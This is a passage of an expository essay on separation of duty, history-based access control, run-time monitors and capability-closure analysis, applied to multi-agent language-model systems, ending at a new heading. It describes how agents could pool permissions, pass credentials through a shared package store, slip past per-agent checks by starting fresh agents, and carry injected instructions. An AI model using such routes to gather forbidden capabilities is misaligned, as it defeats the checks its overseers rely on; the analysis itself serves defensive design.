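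The language can't directly express a policy that requires three or more users. Each bad set concerns a single member of the scope, so a constraint can stop Alice from holding all four purchasing permissions but can't stop Alice and Bob from holding all four between them. Crampton acknowledges this limit, giving the example of a rule that two particular users may not share two roles between them in any way, which might be useful against collusion. He suggests that adding a fourth part to the constraint could allow such a rule. Without that addition, an administrator can still require a third person indirectly by excluding enough pairs of roles, but this also forbids some safe arrangements.

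A constraint's context determines what the system checks. A static constraint applies to the roles and permissions assigned to users, a dynamic one applies to those currently in use, and a historical one applies to what users have done over time. A user who satisfies a static constraint on two roles also satisfies the dynamic version, because users can activate only the roles they belong to.

But satisfying a static constraint does not guarantee that the historical version holds. In Li and colleagues' example, Bob places an order while he has the ordering permission. An administrator then replaces that permission with the payment permission, and Bob pays for his own order. He never held both permissions at once. The firm could prevent this by finishing or cancelling all of Bob's open orders before he changes jobs, which is practical because people change jobs rarely. It would be harder with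 agents that receive new permissions for every task, since they might change jobs many times in an hour.

Static rules can also be too strict. A firm might have two clerks who each order goods and pay only for what the other has ordered. Every purchase then involves two people, but any static rule against holding both permissions would forbid the arrangement. To allow it safely, the system has to record who placed each order. Crampton follows Simon and Zurko in calling static separation of duty unrealistic because it doesn't capture most of the controls that organisations use. This seems too sweeping, since a static rule would have suited a case like Barings.

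## Theory of history-based rules: who may do what next

A static rule doesn't depend on who placed an order, so Bob could pay for his own order even though he never held both permissions at once. Li and colleagues describe an alternative in which the system records who performed each step of a purchase and checks the record before allowing the next step. Bob may then hold both permissions, at once or in turn, but still can't pay for anything he ordered.

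This is dynamic separation of duty, which limits what a party may do next based on what it has already done. It is stricter than the session limit that the American standard calls by the same name.

### Records that carry their own history

Sandhu (1988), in *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties*, proposed storing a record's history with the record itself. A transaction control expression is a list, attached to a record, of the operations that people may perform on it and the role each operation requires. As people perform the operations, the list becomes the record's history. Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, compared this to a paper form, which carries its own signatures. A database usually keeps that information in a separate audit trail.

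His example is a voucher for a cheque. A clerk prepares it, a supervisor approves it and a clerk issues the cheque, and all three must be different people.

| Event | Prepare | Approve | Issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| New voucher | a clerk | a supervisor | a clerk |
| Tom prepares it | Tom | a supervisor | a clerk |
| Dick approves it | Tom | Dick | a clerk |
| Harry issues the cheque | Tom | Dick | Harry |

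If Tom tries to issue the cheque after Dick's approval, the system refuses because Tom's name is already on the voucher. He can still issue cheques on vouchers that other clerks prepared, which a static rule would forbid.

A voucher goes through a dozen steps at most, so the system can store its whole history. An account may receive debits and credits for decades, and a firm with a few dozen clerks would run out of people if each one required a different person. In Sandhu's solution, nobody changes an account directly. Debits and credits happen only as a side effect of steps on a voucher, and the system uses the voucher's history to keep the duties separate. For the account itself, the system needs to keep only a short record, such as who opened it, so that it can stop people from approving cheques on accounts they opened themselves.

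A cloud spending limit is like the account in Sandhu's design, so no agent could change it directly. Each increase would be a separate request that recorded who proposed it and who approved it, and the system could refuse an approval from the agent that wanted to spend the money.

Sandhu also argued for splitting the work when a program makes the approval decision. Others had argued that this has no benefit, and that one program could do all three steps as long as its programmer didn't use it in production. Sandhu wanted three separate programs, with a rule that no single programmer could modify all of them. For language-model agents, the equivalent might be to have different people write the instructions for the agent that proposes and the agent that approves. This would help against a careless or dishonest author, but it would help less against a weakness in the underlying model if both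 agents run on the same model.

### When staff do more than one job

Nash and Poland argue in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (1990) that office workers do not keep to fixed jobs. In their example, an invoice must be entered, verified and authorised for payment. Data entry clerks, purchasing officers and supervisors normally do one step each, but an idle officer will help enter a backlog, and a supervisor may verify a complicated invoice. However, an officer never verifies an invoice he entered himself.

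Object-based separation of duty lets a user perform a transaction on an item if the user is authorised for that type of transaction and has performed no other transaction on that item. Suppose an officer, Ann, enters an invoice. She cannot then verify it, but another officer can, and a supervisor who has neither entered nor verified it can authorise the payment.

To implement this, each invoice has a label with a space for every type of transaction. Each space holds a user's name or a mark meaning either "not yet executed" or "not permitted". Before each transaction, the system checks that the user may perform it, that the invoice allows it and that the user's name isn't in another space. If someone changes the invoice, the system can erase the names from the steps that need repeating.

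At lunchtime, the only supervisor in the office may already have entered or verified the invoice, and the rule then bars them from authorising the payment. Nash and Poland warn that staff will break rules that leave them no way to proceed, for example by borrowing passwords. They suggest that a colleague could rerun the earlier step without changing any data, so that the colleague's name replaces the supervisor's. The supervisor can then authorise the payment.

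This keeps two names on the invoice, but the supervisor is now approving figures that he produced. The protection depends on whether the colleague checks the figures before taking responsibility for them. A junior clerk may not want to refuse a supervisor, and an agent asked to re-sign another agent's work could sign in a second without checking anything.

### The Chinese Wall

Access can also depend on which files a person has already read. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) describes a rule for financial analysts, who must not advise a company if they have inside knowledge of its competitor. The system groups files by company, and groups competing companies into conflict-of-interest classes. An analyst may read files from at most one company in each class.

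A new analyst may open any client's file first. Suppose she opens one on Oil Company A. She may then open one on Bank A, because banks and oil companies don't compete, but the system refuses her request for Oil Company B. If she had started with Oil Company B, the system would have refused her Oil Company A instead. Reading one client's file therefore blocks her from its competitors' files, so what she may open next depends on what she has already chosen to read.

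A static rule could assign each analyst a permitted set of companies in advance, one from each class. With three classes of three companies each, there are 27 such sets. But this takes away the analyst's choice. And if a colleague falls ill and a manager wants to move the analyst to that colleague's client, the list of permitted companies won't show whether she has already read a competitor's files.

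Restricting what each analyst can read is not enough, because one analyst can copy confidential information into a file that another can read. Suppose User A can read Oil Company A and Bank A, and User B can read Oil Company B and Bank A. If User A copies Oil Company A's plans into Bank A's file, User B can read them. Brewer and Nash prevent this by letting an analyst write to a company's file only if that analyst cannot read any other company's confidential files.

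This makes writing much harder than reading. In *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised*, Capozucca, Cristiá and colleagues (2024) point out that an analyst who can edit one company's file loses that ability after reading a second company's file, and can't write to the second file either. The original paper left this revocation implicit and didn't make clear whether someone who had read nothing could write anywhere. Capozucca and colleagues disagreed about which interpretation was right, but concluded that both protect confidentiality. After tightening some definitions, they used software to check proofs of all the original theorems. They also endorse T. Y. Lin's 1989 correction that conflict need not spread through a group, since two readers may each have a conflict with an author but none with each other.

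A similar rule would have stopped the GitHub demonstration if it had treated the user's public and private repositories as competitors. Unlike a limit on each session, such a rule still applies after the session ends.

A history-based rule works only if the system ties each history to the right party. Brewer and Nash insist that the history must belong to the human user, not to each combination of user and program, because otherwise a person could open competing companies' files through different programs. An operator who starts a new agent for each file creates the same problem. Each agent's history starts empty, so no agent breaks the rule, but the operator receives everything they report.

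### Kinds of separation of duty

By 1997 the literature had so many versions of separation of duty that Simon and Zurko sorted them into five kinds. Suppose Bob wants to order goods and pay for them, in a purchase that also includes recording the invoice and confirming delivery. What Bob may do depends on which kind applies.

| Kind | Rule | Can Bob order and pay for the same goods? |
|---|---|---|
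| Strong exclusion (static) | Nobody may belong to both roles | Only if someone moves him between roles |
| Simple dynamic | Nobody may use both roles at the same time | Yes, by switching roles |
| Object-based | Nobody may act twice on the same item | No |
| Operational | A person's roles may not together cover the whole task | Yes, if they don't cover every step |
| History-based | Nobody may perform every step on the same item | Yes, if someone else does another step |

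Simon and Zurko introduced the history-based kind as the most flexible. It allows harmless overlaps that the object-based rule forbids, such as letting the person who ordered the goods also record the invoice. But as the table shows, it doesn't stop one person from doing a dangerous pair of steps within a longer task. The firm would need to treat ordering and paying as a separate task, as Li and colleagues did when they gave the pair its own policy.

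Some rules also depend on the order of steps. Someone must complete a purchase request before anyone approves it, but if it needs two approvals, they can usually come in either order. Nash and Poland describe the RGL250, a hand-held device for payment instructions between banks, of which several thousand were in use. An officer from a "Green" team and one from a "Yellow" team each had to authorise an instruction, in either order, before the device would produce the code that proved it genuine.

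Gligor, Gavrila and Ferraiolo (1998), in *On the formal definition of separation-of-duty policies and their composition*, formally defined many separation-of-duty properties and worked out how they relate to one another. They also studied when such policies can be combined.

### What a monitor can enforce

Enforcing any of these rules requires a mechanism that monitors events and intervenes. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out the limits of any mechanism that observes a program's steps and stops the program when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor bases its decisions only on the steps so far. It doesn't analyse the program's code, and it can't take into account what the program might do later or would have done in other circumstances.

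The policy must therefore meet three conditions. Whether a run is acceptable must depend only on that run, not on other runs. If the start of a run is unacceptable, nothing later can make the run acceptable, because the program might stop before then. Every violation must show up after a finite number of steps. Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens.

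Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". In the first state, the program may send any number of messages. Reading a file moves the monitor permanently to the second state, where it stops the program if it tries to send a message. A monitor can enforce any rule of the form "never A after B" in the same way. For Bob, B is placing a particular order and A is paying for it. Basin and colleagues (2012) accordingly count history-based access control among the policies that a monitor can enforce.

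"No secret information gets out" is not such a policy. Suppose an agent reads a confidential file and then sends the message "See you at three". The message reveals nothing about the file if the agent would have sent it whatever the file said, but it reveals something if the agent would have written "four" had the file been different. Both cases can produce exactly the same run, so no monitor can tell them apart by watching the run.

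Blocking some runs can even create a leak. Suppose a secret and a public output are each 0 or 1, and all four combinations can occur, so the output reveals nothing about the secret. If a monitor blocks the two runs in which the values differ, the output always equals the secret and therefore reveals it, even though the monitor added no new runs.

A monitor can therefore prevent leaks only by enforcing a stricter rule. "Never send after reading" stops the agent from leaking the file in a message, but it also stops it from telling a colleague that the job is finished. Forbidding a combination of capabilities also blocks harmless actions in this way. The monitor also has to recognise every way of sending, which in the Hugging Face incident included naming a folder. The run-time monitors that researchers have since built for language-model agents have the same problem.

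Several monitors can work together, and each policy remains enforced because blocking more runs never breaks a safety property. A monitor that blocks everything therefore satisfies every such policy. "Every invoice eventually gets paid" is not a safety property, since an unpaid invoice could still be paid later. With a deadline, a monitor could detect a violation, but stopping the program still wouldn't pay the invoice. *More Enforceable Security Policies* studies stronger monitors that can insert actions, or suppress one without ending the program, but they still can't supply a second person to approve a payment.

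### Workflows that nobody may finish

Suppose only two people are available to handle Sandhu's voucher. Tom is a clerk and may prepare vouchers and issue cheques. Dick is a supervisor and may do any of the three steps. If a different person must do each step, they cannot complete the voucher. Tom can prepare it and Dick can approve it, but then neither may issue the cheque, even though nobody has broken a rule and the monitor has worked correctly.

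The workflow satisfiability problem is to decide whether a workflow can be completed, given its steps, who may perform each one, and a set of constraints, such as that two steps need different people. A workflow can be completed if every step can be assigned to an authorised person without breaking a constraint. The voucher workflow has only four candidate assignments, because only Dick can approve.

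| Prepare | Approve | Issue | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | Dick | Tom | Tom does two steps |
| Tom | Dick | Dick | Dick does two steps |
| Dick | Dick | Tom | Dick does two steps |
| Dick | Dick | Dick | Dick does everything |

The firm could let the same person prepare the voucher and issue the cheque, as long as someone else approves it. The assignment in the top row then works. But the voucher can still get stuck if Dick prepares it while Tom is at lunch, because nobody else can approve it. To avoid this, the system has to check before each step whether the remaining steps could still be completed. Here it would refuse to let Dick prepare the voucher, even though he is authorised to.

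Under the Chinese Wall policy, analysts' early choices can also leave nobody allowed to do later work. Brewer and Nash prove that a firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest conflict class. Five analysts may be enough for five car makers, but if all five choose to read Oil Company A's files, none of them may then read the files of its competitor, Oil Company B.

Checking every possible assignment soon becomes impractical. Five steps with 100 authorised people each allow ten billion assignments. Qihua Wang and Ninghui Li showed that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Map colouring is again a special case, in which steps are countries, people are colours, and two countries share a border if their steps need different people.

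However, most workflows have few steps, which makes the problem much easier. Suppose there are five steps and the only constraints are that certain pairs need different people. A program can leave any step with at least five authorised people until last, because the other four steps use at most four of them. It needs to search only the steps with four or fewer candidates, which gives at most 4⁵, or 1,024, assignments, however many people the firm employs. Jason Crampton, Gregory Gutin and Anders Yeo later found a faster method, whose running time grows roughly as 2 to the power of the number of steps. For 20 steps, that is about a million, whereas the simpler search might have to try as many as 19²⁰ assignments, a 26-digit number.

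This shortcut doesn't work for every constraint. If the person who issues a cheque must not be related to the person who approved it, an approver might be related to every available clerk, however many there are. Wang and Li showed that when constraints can use arbitrary relationships between people, limiting the number of steps probably doesn't make the problem easy.

### An early proposal for software agents

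Engelbrecht, Botha and Harmse, in *Access Control and Separation of Duty in Agent-Based Workflow Environments* (2002), proposed giving this work to mobile agents, programs that move between computers on a network. Each agent carries the steps and constraints of one business process, such as a tax refund, and a list of who may do what. It then assigns the steps to people.

In the tax example, a clerk prepares a cheque, two managers or directors separately approve or reject it, someone at director level or above finalises the decision, and another person issues the cheque. The agent starts with the step that has the fewest candidates, finalising the decision, and assigns it to User 1, who has less work than the other candidate. It then removes User 1 from the candidates for the approval steps, and removes User 6 from those for issuing the cheque because User 6 is related to User 1. It continues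 until every step has a person, or it reports a failure.

The procedure cannot change an earlier choice, so it can apparently fail when a solution exists. Suppose three steps need three different people. Ann or Ben can do one step, and Ben or Cat can do either of the others. If the agent picks Ben over Ann for that one step because he is less busy, only Cat is left for the other two and the process fails. If the agent had picked Ann, Ben and Cat could have done the remaining steps.

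Engelbrecht and colleagues argue that a conspiracy would need many more people, because the agent chooses who does each step. They don't test this, and choosing by workload may be a weak defence, since conspirators could keep their workloads low to get chosen. Clark and Wilson had suggested choosing people at random, which would be harder to exploit. The constraints in the tax example apply only to the human staff. The agent chooses the approvers, stores their decisions and can itself void the cheque, and no rule separates those powers.

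## Theory of reachable authority: what a set of permissions can turn into

Static and history-based rules can both miss a permission that lets its holder grant other permissions. On Google Cloud, for example, even after a check finds no violation, an agent with the Billing Account Administrator role could give billing permissions to a second agent that can already deploy. The second agent would then hold the forbidden pair.

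### The safety question

Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman studied this problem in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). They described a system as a table with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object (anything subjects can have rights over, including other subjects). Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A command checks that certain rights are present, then changes the table by adding or deleting rights, or by creating or destroying subjects and objects. For example, a command might let a file's owner give anyone the right to read it.

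The safety question is whether any sequence of commands starting from a given table could put a particular right into a cell that didn't have it. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can answer this for every set of commands.

Their proof simulates a computer in the table. The computer reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time. Each square becomes a subject, and the symbol on it becomes a right that the subject has over itself. Another right links each subject to the next to keep the squares in order. A further right marks the square being read and the computer's current state. Each instruction becomes a command that checks these rights and changes them. When the computer reaches the end of the tape, a command creates a new subject. The right that stands for the computer's final state can then appear in the table exactly when the computer finishes. A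 general method for answering the safety question would therefore solve the halting problem, which the *SoK* theorem about verifying agents also relies on.

The proof depends on an unlimited supply of new subjects. If nobody can create anything, the table has a fixed size and a program could in principle check every version of it, although ten subjects with five possible rights in each cell allow 2⁵⁰⁰ versions. The question also becomes decidable if each command makes only one change, because a command then can't create a new tape square and attach it to the tape in the same step.

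The theorem rules out only a method that works for every system, so a company can still check its own. But agents that start other agents and give them permissions are using something like the creation command, so limiting the number of agents makes the check easier and saves money.

### Take-grant graphs

Another way to get an answer is to allow only a few fixed kinds of command. In a take-grant graph, each subject or object is a point, and an arrow labelled with rights runs from the holder to the thing the rights apply to. If A has the take right over B, A can copy any right that B holds. If A has the grant right over B, A can give B any right that A holds. Subjects can also create new points and give up rights.

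In *A Linear Time Algorithm for Deciding Subject Security* (1977), Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder proved that in a graph where every point is a subject that can act, a subject can obtain a right exactly when a chain of take or grant arrows connects it to another subject that already has it. A program can test this by following the arrows, in time proportional to the size of the graph.

Permissions can pass along the chain whichever way its arrows point. Suppose a planning agent has a billing permission and the take right over a worker agent. The worker can still get the billing permission, even though the take right by itself only lets permissions pass from the worker to the planner. First, the worker creates an empty folder, with the take and grant rights over it. The planner then takes the grant right over the folder from the worker and uses it to put the billing permission there. Finally,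 the worker takes the permission from the folder.

This works only if the planner cooperates, and the theorem assumes that everyone does. Snyder later studied the minimum number of subjects that must take part in such a transfer, which is more relevant to separation of duty. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's package store served the same purpose as the folder, because one agent left credentials there and others picked them up.

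### Rules that need several inputs

A take-grant graph shows where a right can be passed, but it cannot represent two rights combining into an ability that neither gives alone. In March 2026, Cosimo Spera of the company Minerva CQ proposed capability hypergraphs to represent such combinations. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) defines a capability hypergraph as a list of capabilities and a list of rules. Each rule has one or more inputs and one or more outputs, and it fires only when all its inputs are present. For example, a rule could have "deploy" and "administer billing" as inputs and "unlimited spending" as its output.

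The closure of a set of capabilities is everything obtainable from it by applying the rules until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. To compute the closure, a program can track how many inputs each rule still lacks. Whenever a capability is added, the program lowers the count for every rule that uses it, and when a count reaches zero, it adds that rule's outputs. With n capabilities and m rules of at most k inputs each, the work grows in proportion to n + mk.

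This question is far easier to answer than Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's because the list of n capabilities is fixed and rules only add to what an agent has. The process stops after at most n additions, and the order in which rules fire doesn't change the result. If a system can also take capabilities away, order matters, and checking the system means searching the states it can reach.

Spera's main theorem is that two safe sets of capabilities can have an unsafe union. The proof uses only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and a forbidden f, and one rule that u₁ and u₂ together give f. An agent with only u₁ can't reach f, and neither can an agent with only u₂, but the two agents can reach it if they combine their capabilities. Testing each agent separately therefore can't establish that the group is safe.

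Saltzer and Schroeder's lock with two keys already depends on this effect, as does every forbidden pair. Spera acknowledges that the link between such rules and Horn clauses, a standard form of if-then statement in logic, is classical, and describes the effect as a general property of conjunctive rules. The paper expresses it in Datalog, a database query language built from such statements. The Datalog version of the theorem is too strong as written, because it covers every program. For example, if a program's only rule were "u₁ gives f", the union of any two safe sets would be safe.

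A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set that becomes safe when any one member is removed, such as {u₁, u₂}. Two safe agents can form an unsafe pair exactly when some minimal unsafe set has two or more members. Splitting those members between two agents leaves each agent safe but makes the pair unsafe. If every minimal unsafe set has only one member, any unsafe union must contain one of those members, and the agent that contributed it was already unsafe.

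To test a group of agents, Spera pools all their capabilities and looks for a minimal unsafe set in the pool. This is stricter than separation of duty. If Bob orders and Alice pays, the pool contains both permissions, so their firm would fail the test despite dividing the work correctly. Li and colleagues avoid this with policies that specify how many users must take part. If a task should need three agents, a program could compute the closure of each pair of agents rather than of the whole group.

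### A telecom company's customer service

*From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (Spera, 2026) applies the method to a model of a telecom company with 12 capabilities and six rules. Two of the capabilities are forbidden, changing a customer's payment details and exporting account data in bulk.

| Rule | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | classify intent | read billing; query service catalogue |
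| 2 | classify intent; look up customer | read payments |
| 3 | read billing; check credit eligibility | apply credit |
| 4 | query service catalogue; check service eligibility | start or upgrade a service |
| 5 | look up customer | log dispute; check credit eligibility; check service eligibility |
| 6 | read billing; read payments | export accounts in bulk (forbidden) |

A company has three agents, for billing, service and payments. According to Spera, each is safe alone, but the billing and payment agents together can export the accounts, because one reads billing data and the other reads payment data.

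Under these rules, each of the three agents is unsafe on its own. All three can classify a customer's intent and look up the customer, and those two capabilities are enough to make them unsafe. In the first round, rule 1 adds reading billing and querying the catalogue, rule 2 adds reading payments, and rule 5 adds logging disputes and checking both kinds of eligibility. In the second round, rule 3 adds applying credits, rule 4 adds starting services, and rule 6 adds the bulk export. The closure contains every capability except changing payment details.

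The paper gives two closures for the billing agent, one with six capabilities and one with nine. Both omit the capability to read payments, which rule 2 supplies. In a later worked session, the paper lists a closure that contains both reading billing and reading payments, the two inputs of rule 6, and calls the session safe. That check covers only the capabilities the agents hold at the start, not the closure.

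The list of minimal unsafe sets is also incomplete. The rules produce five, but Spera gives only two: changing payment details, and reading billing together with reading payments.

| Minimal unsafe set | Why it is unsafe |
|---|---|
| change payment details | forbidden itself |
| export accounts in bulk | forbidden itself |
| read billing; read payments | rule 6 |
| classify intent; read payments | rule 1 gives read billing, then rule 6 |
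| classify intent; look up customer | rules 1 and 2 give both inputs of rule 6 |

The paper proposes a gate that admits an agent to a session only if the combined capabilities contain neither of the two sets it lists. Under the paper's own rules, this gate would miss most of the ways to reach the export. A gate that listed all five sets would block any agent that could both work out what a customer wanted and find the customer's record, so agents could do hardly any customer service.

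The mistake is more likely to be in the rules, which the closure applies whether or not they are true. Rule 1 presumably means that an agent usually reads the bill after understanding the request, not that understanding the request gives it permission to do so. If rule 1 no longer supplied billing access and the company dropped rule 2, each of the three agents would be safe alone and only the billing and payment agents together would be dangerous, as the paper intends. Even then, it isn't clear why reading one customer's bill and payments should allow the export of everyone's accounts.

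A smaller example shows the effect under the same rules. One agent can classify intent, read billing, log disputes and check credit eligibility. Its closure adds querying the catalogue and applying credits, both of which are allowed. Another agent can only read payments. Each agent is safe alone, but together they meet the conditions of rule 6.

The same mechanism can produce useful abilities, which Spera presents as sales opportunities. The first example fails because neither agent can check whether the customer is eligible for a service. Spera corrects this within the published proof, writing "Wait" and trying other agents before reaching a pair that can start a service together but not separately.

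### Joining, leaving and injected instructions

Spera requires a check when an agent joins a session but not when one leaves, because removing capabilities never makes a safe set unsafe. This is correct for the capabilities that remain, but an agent that read the billing records may have saved a copy in a shared file before leaving. An agent that joins later to read payments can use both. Bob's change from ordering to paying left the same gap. The check could close this gap by counting every capability that any agent has had since the session began.

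Spera also treats prompt injection as an attempt to add a rule to the system, one whose inputs the agent already has and whose output is forbidden. A gate with a record of what each tool does would refuse such a call however the attacker worded the request, which is an advantage over a filter that looks for suspicious phrases.

But the paper goes further and claims that someone who makes the agent use only permitted tools "is not attacking at all". By that definition, an outsider who gets the agent to apply a credit to the wrong account isn't attacking, since applying credits is permitted. The gate could stop this only if it also checked whose account it was and who had asked for the credit.

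### Three claims that fail

Some of the framework's other mathematical results are wrong. One is the claim that the benefit of gaining capabilities is submodular, meaning that a new capability never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. In the three-capability example, the closure has 0 members if the agent starts with nothing, 1 if it starts with only u₁ or only u₂, and 3 if it starts with both. Adding u₂ therefore gains 2 members when the agent already has u₁, but only 1 when it has nothing.

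The claim would be true if every rule had a single input. It fails because some rules need several inputs together, which is the kind of dependency the framework was designed to represent. Spera relies on the claim to guarantee that an agent choosing what to offer a customer one step at a time, always taking the largest immediate gain, will achieve at least 63 per cent of the best possible result. The paper leaves forbidden outputs out of the count, but this doesn't restore the guarantee, because Rule 4 gives the same values of 0, 1, 1 and 3 with nothing forbidden involved.

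The shortfall can be large. Suppose an agent may acquire two capabilities. X and Y together unlock 100 others, but neither unlocks anything alone, while Z and W each unlock one. The step-by-step method picks Z and W and gains 4 capabilities, counting Z and W themselves, when X and Y would have gained it 102.

A program can quickly decide whether a given set B is a minimal unsafe set. It confirms that the closure of B contains something forbidden, then confirms that removing any single member leaves a set whose closure is safe. Checking single removals is enough, because every smaller subset of B lies inside one of these safe sets. The test takes |B| + 1 closures, or three for a pair. Another claim is that this problem is coNP-complete, which would put it among problems with no known fast method. If that were true, this test would prove that P equals NP, which is a major open question in computer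 science.

Spera repeats the mistaken claim in the Datalog paper and derives it a second way. The error seems to come from confusing finding one minimal unsafe set with finding all of them. Finding all of them can be impractical because there may be too many to write down. If a forbidden capability has 20 prerequisites and an agent can get each in two ways, there are more than a million. Finding the smallest unsafe set that doesn't itself include a forbidden capability is also hard, because it includes the set cover problem that made Li and colleagues' policies hard to check.

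Neither difficulty matters much for a system like the telecom model. A program could test all 4,096 sets of the model's 12 capabilities almost instantly. A security team can also check a particular group of agents without the full list, by computing one closure of their pooled capabilities.

The third error is in Spera's "first-step lemma", which concerns an audit report meant to show which capabilities an agent could safely gain next. Part of the report lists capabilities that are the only missing input of some rule, and according to the lemma, any safe new capability must be on this list. The lemma fails whenever a new capability doesn't yet complete a rule. For example, an agent with no capabilities can safely gain u₁, since u₂ is still missing, but u₁ isn't on the list because no rule is missing only u₁.

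This matters most for combinations of three or more capabilities. If three capabilities together allow something forbidden, an agent could acquire the first two without either appearing on the list. The third would then be the only missing input, but the list omits it because gaining it would be unsafe. The report also ranks other capabilities by how much each would add, but it shows only the top few, and the first capabilities acquired in a dangerous combination would tend to rank low.

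None of these errors affects the closure itself or the three-capability proof.

### How common joint dependencies are

Spera reports that 42.6 per cent of 900 recorded runs by agents using several tools contained at least one joint dependency (95 per cent confidence interval 39.4 to 45.8). The runs came from two public benchmarks, and the share was 47.4 per cent in ToolBench and 36.5 per cent in TaskBench. Spera also planned to measure AgentBench and Gorilla, but those results were pending.

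For ToolBench, a program labelled a dependency as joint when a step needed several earlier capabilities together and no single one of them could explain it. TaskBench already had labels for the dependencies between its tools. Two people also labelled a tenth of the runs by hand, and on ToolBench their agreement scored 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That score measures how well the two people agreed with each other, not how often the program was right. Spera acknowledges that the program could have over- or under-counted joint dependencies.

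A joint dependency can be harmless, as when booking a flight requires both a chosen flight and the passenger's details. The figure therefore supports allowing rules with several inputs in a model of agents' tools, but it doesn't measure how many runs brought together a forbidden combination. The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for mistakes in labelling the runs.

In the Datalog paper, Spera attributes the 42.6 per cent figure to sessions in the telecom deployment, which contradicts the original account that it came from public benchmark runs. Spera also writes that in 38.2 per cent of sessions with joint dependencies, two safe sets combined to reach something forbidden. In the original experiment, that figure measured how often a simple planner started a step before all its inputs were ready, which is a scheduling mistake with no necessary connection to safety.

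### Influence between agents

Computing a closure requires someone to write down every rule by which capabilities combine. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) instead uses a graph of agents, with an arrow from one agent to another if the first might influence the second. It treats each agent as potentially able to use all the permissions of the agents it can reach.

An arrow from agent U to agent V has two requirements, the first of which is that the agents can "meet". They meet if U can write to something that V can read, or if the two can message each other directly. Parisel treats direct messaging as influence in both directions because an agent that only receives tasks can still return a result containing injected instructions.

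The arrow also appears only if it is important enough, meaning that its strength is at least a threshold, θ, that the company chooses. To measure strength, Parisel arranges the company's resources in a tree, with divisions at the top and individual files or queues at the bottom. If the smallest unit containing two resources is at depth D, the distance between them is F × 2^−(2D+1), where F is between 1 and 2 and is higher for more sensitive resources. When the agents meet through a shared resource, the arrow's strength is the greatest distance between anything U can write and anything V can read. When they can message each other, all their permissions count.

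In Parisel's invented example, the most sensitive pairs have F = 1.75, which gives four possible distances.

| Smallest unit containing both resources | Depth | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| A team within Finance | 3 | 0.0137 |
| The Finance department | 2 | 0.0547 |
| Operations, which includes Finance and Engineering | 1 | 0.2188 |
| The whole company | 0 | 0.875 |

He sets θ to the third value, so an arrow appears when two agents' permissions span Finance and Engineering. Ten agents have five one-way meetings through shared queues, and four of these are strong enough to become arrows.

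One of the four involves an agent that requests a release and another that decides whether to allow it. The requester writes the evidence that the decider reads. The decider can also read a deployment policy in Engineering, and the requester can write a market-risk report in Finance, so the arrow's strength is exactly θ, or 0.21875. Parisel's method flags the pair for "decision manipulation" because the requester can influence the agent that approves its requests. This is useful to detect because a rule that only required two agents would accept the arrangement.

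However, the two resources that determine the arrow's strength may be unrelated to the influence. Nothing in the example shows the market-risk report affecting the deployment policy. The evidence queue connects the agents, and the distance from that shared resource to itself is zero.

If the company removed the decider's access to the deployment policy, the largest remaining distance would be between the market-risk report and the evidence queue, both in Finance, so the strength would fall to 0.0547. The arrow and the warning would disappear, although the requester could still write misleading evidence and the decider would still read it. At this threshold, the method would also miss an ordering agent that influenced a paying agent in the same finance department, which is where purchasing fraud is most likely. Lowering θ to zero would restore both warnings, but every meeting would then become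 an arrow, and people would have many more arrows to review.

A warning doesn't prove that an attack is possible either. If U can influence V through one queue and V can influence W through another, the graph contains a path from U to W even if V never copies anything from the first queue to the second. The model also leaves out the order of events, conditional approvals and the time it takes to withdraw a permission. Parisel says that a warning identifies an arrangement worth reviewing, not a proven attack route. He leaves it to future work to measure how many warnings are correct.

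By contrast, a closure comes with a list of the rules that fired, which an engineer can try to reproduce step by step. Parisel's graph can reveal a possible problem even where nobody has thought of a rule for it, as long as someone has recorded what each agent can read and write.

The Hugging Face incident would have been difficult for both methods. A closure could have predicted the attack only with a rule covering flaws in the package store that nobody knew about beforehand. Parisel's graph would have needed a record that installing a package also let an agent write messages. Every pair of agents would then have met in both directions. But if the store were the only resource they could use, all the distances would have been zero, and no threshold above zero would have produced an arrow.

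## Model checking of policies that forbid compound states

Spera's closure suits systems in which agents never lose capabilities. If agents can lose them, or may act only at certain moments, a program has to search the situations the system can get into, as a model checker does. An engineer describes the system's possible states and the steps between them, and writes down a property the system should have. The model checker then explores every state reachable from the start. If it finds a violation, it prints the steps that led there, called a counterexample.

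Model checking suits forbidden combinations because they usually concern compound states, which take several facts to describe, such as "agent 1 can deploy and agent 1 can administer billing". An invariant is a statement that must hold in every reachable state.

### The deploy-and-billing example as a model

Suppose a company has two agents, and the only capabilities that matter are deploy and billing administration. Each agent either holds or lacks each capability, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible states. Agent 1 starts with deploy and agent 2 with billing. Either agent may delegate a capability it holds, which gives the other agent a copy. The invariant is that no agent ever holds both capabilities.

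The model checker finds a violation after one step.

| Step | Agent 1 holds | Agent 2 holds |
|---|---|---|
| Start | deploy | billing |
| Agent 2 delegates billing | deploy, billing | billing |

Only four of the 16 states are reachable, since neither agent loses the capability it started with. Three of those four break the invariant.

The company can fix this by adding a guard, a condition on the delegation step, that lets an agent delegate a capability only if the recipient doesn't hold the other one. The invariant then holds, but the two agents can no longer delegate to each other because each already holds one of the two capabilities. If the company adds a third agent that starts with neither, the first two can delegate to it. The model then has 64 possible states, but only three are reachable, in which the third agent holds nothing, deploy or billing.

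The same guard could still fail in a real system. The model treats checking the condition and granting the capability as a single step, but real software might check first and grant a moment later. If agent 1 offers deploy to agent 3 while agent 2 offers it billing, both checks may find that agent 3 holds neither capability, and both grants may then go through. If the model had separate steps for checking and granting, the model checker would find a counterexample with two checks followed by two grants. It can't detect that the steps in the original model were too coarse.

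### Asking instead of delegating

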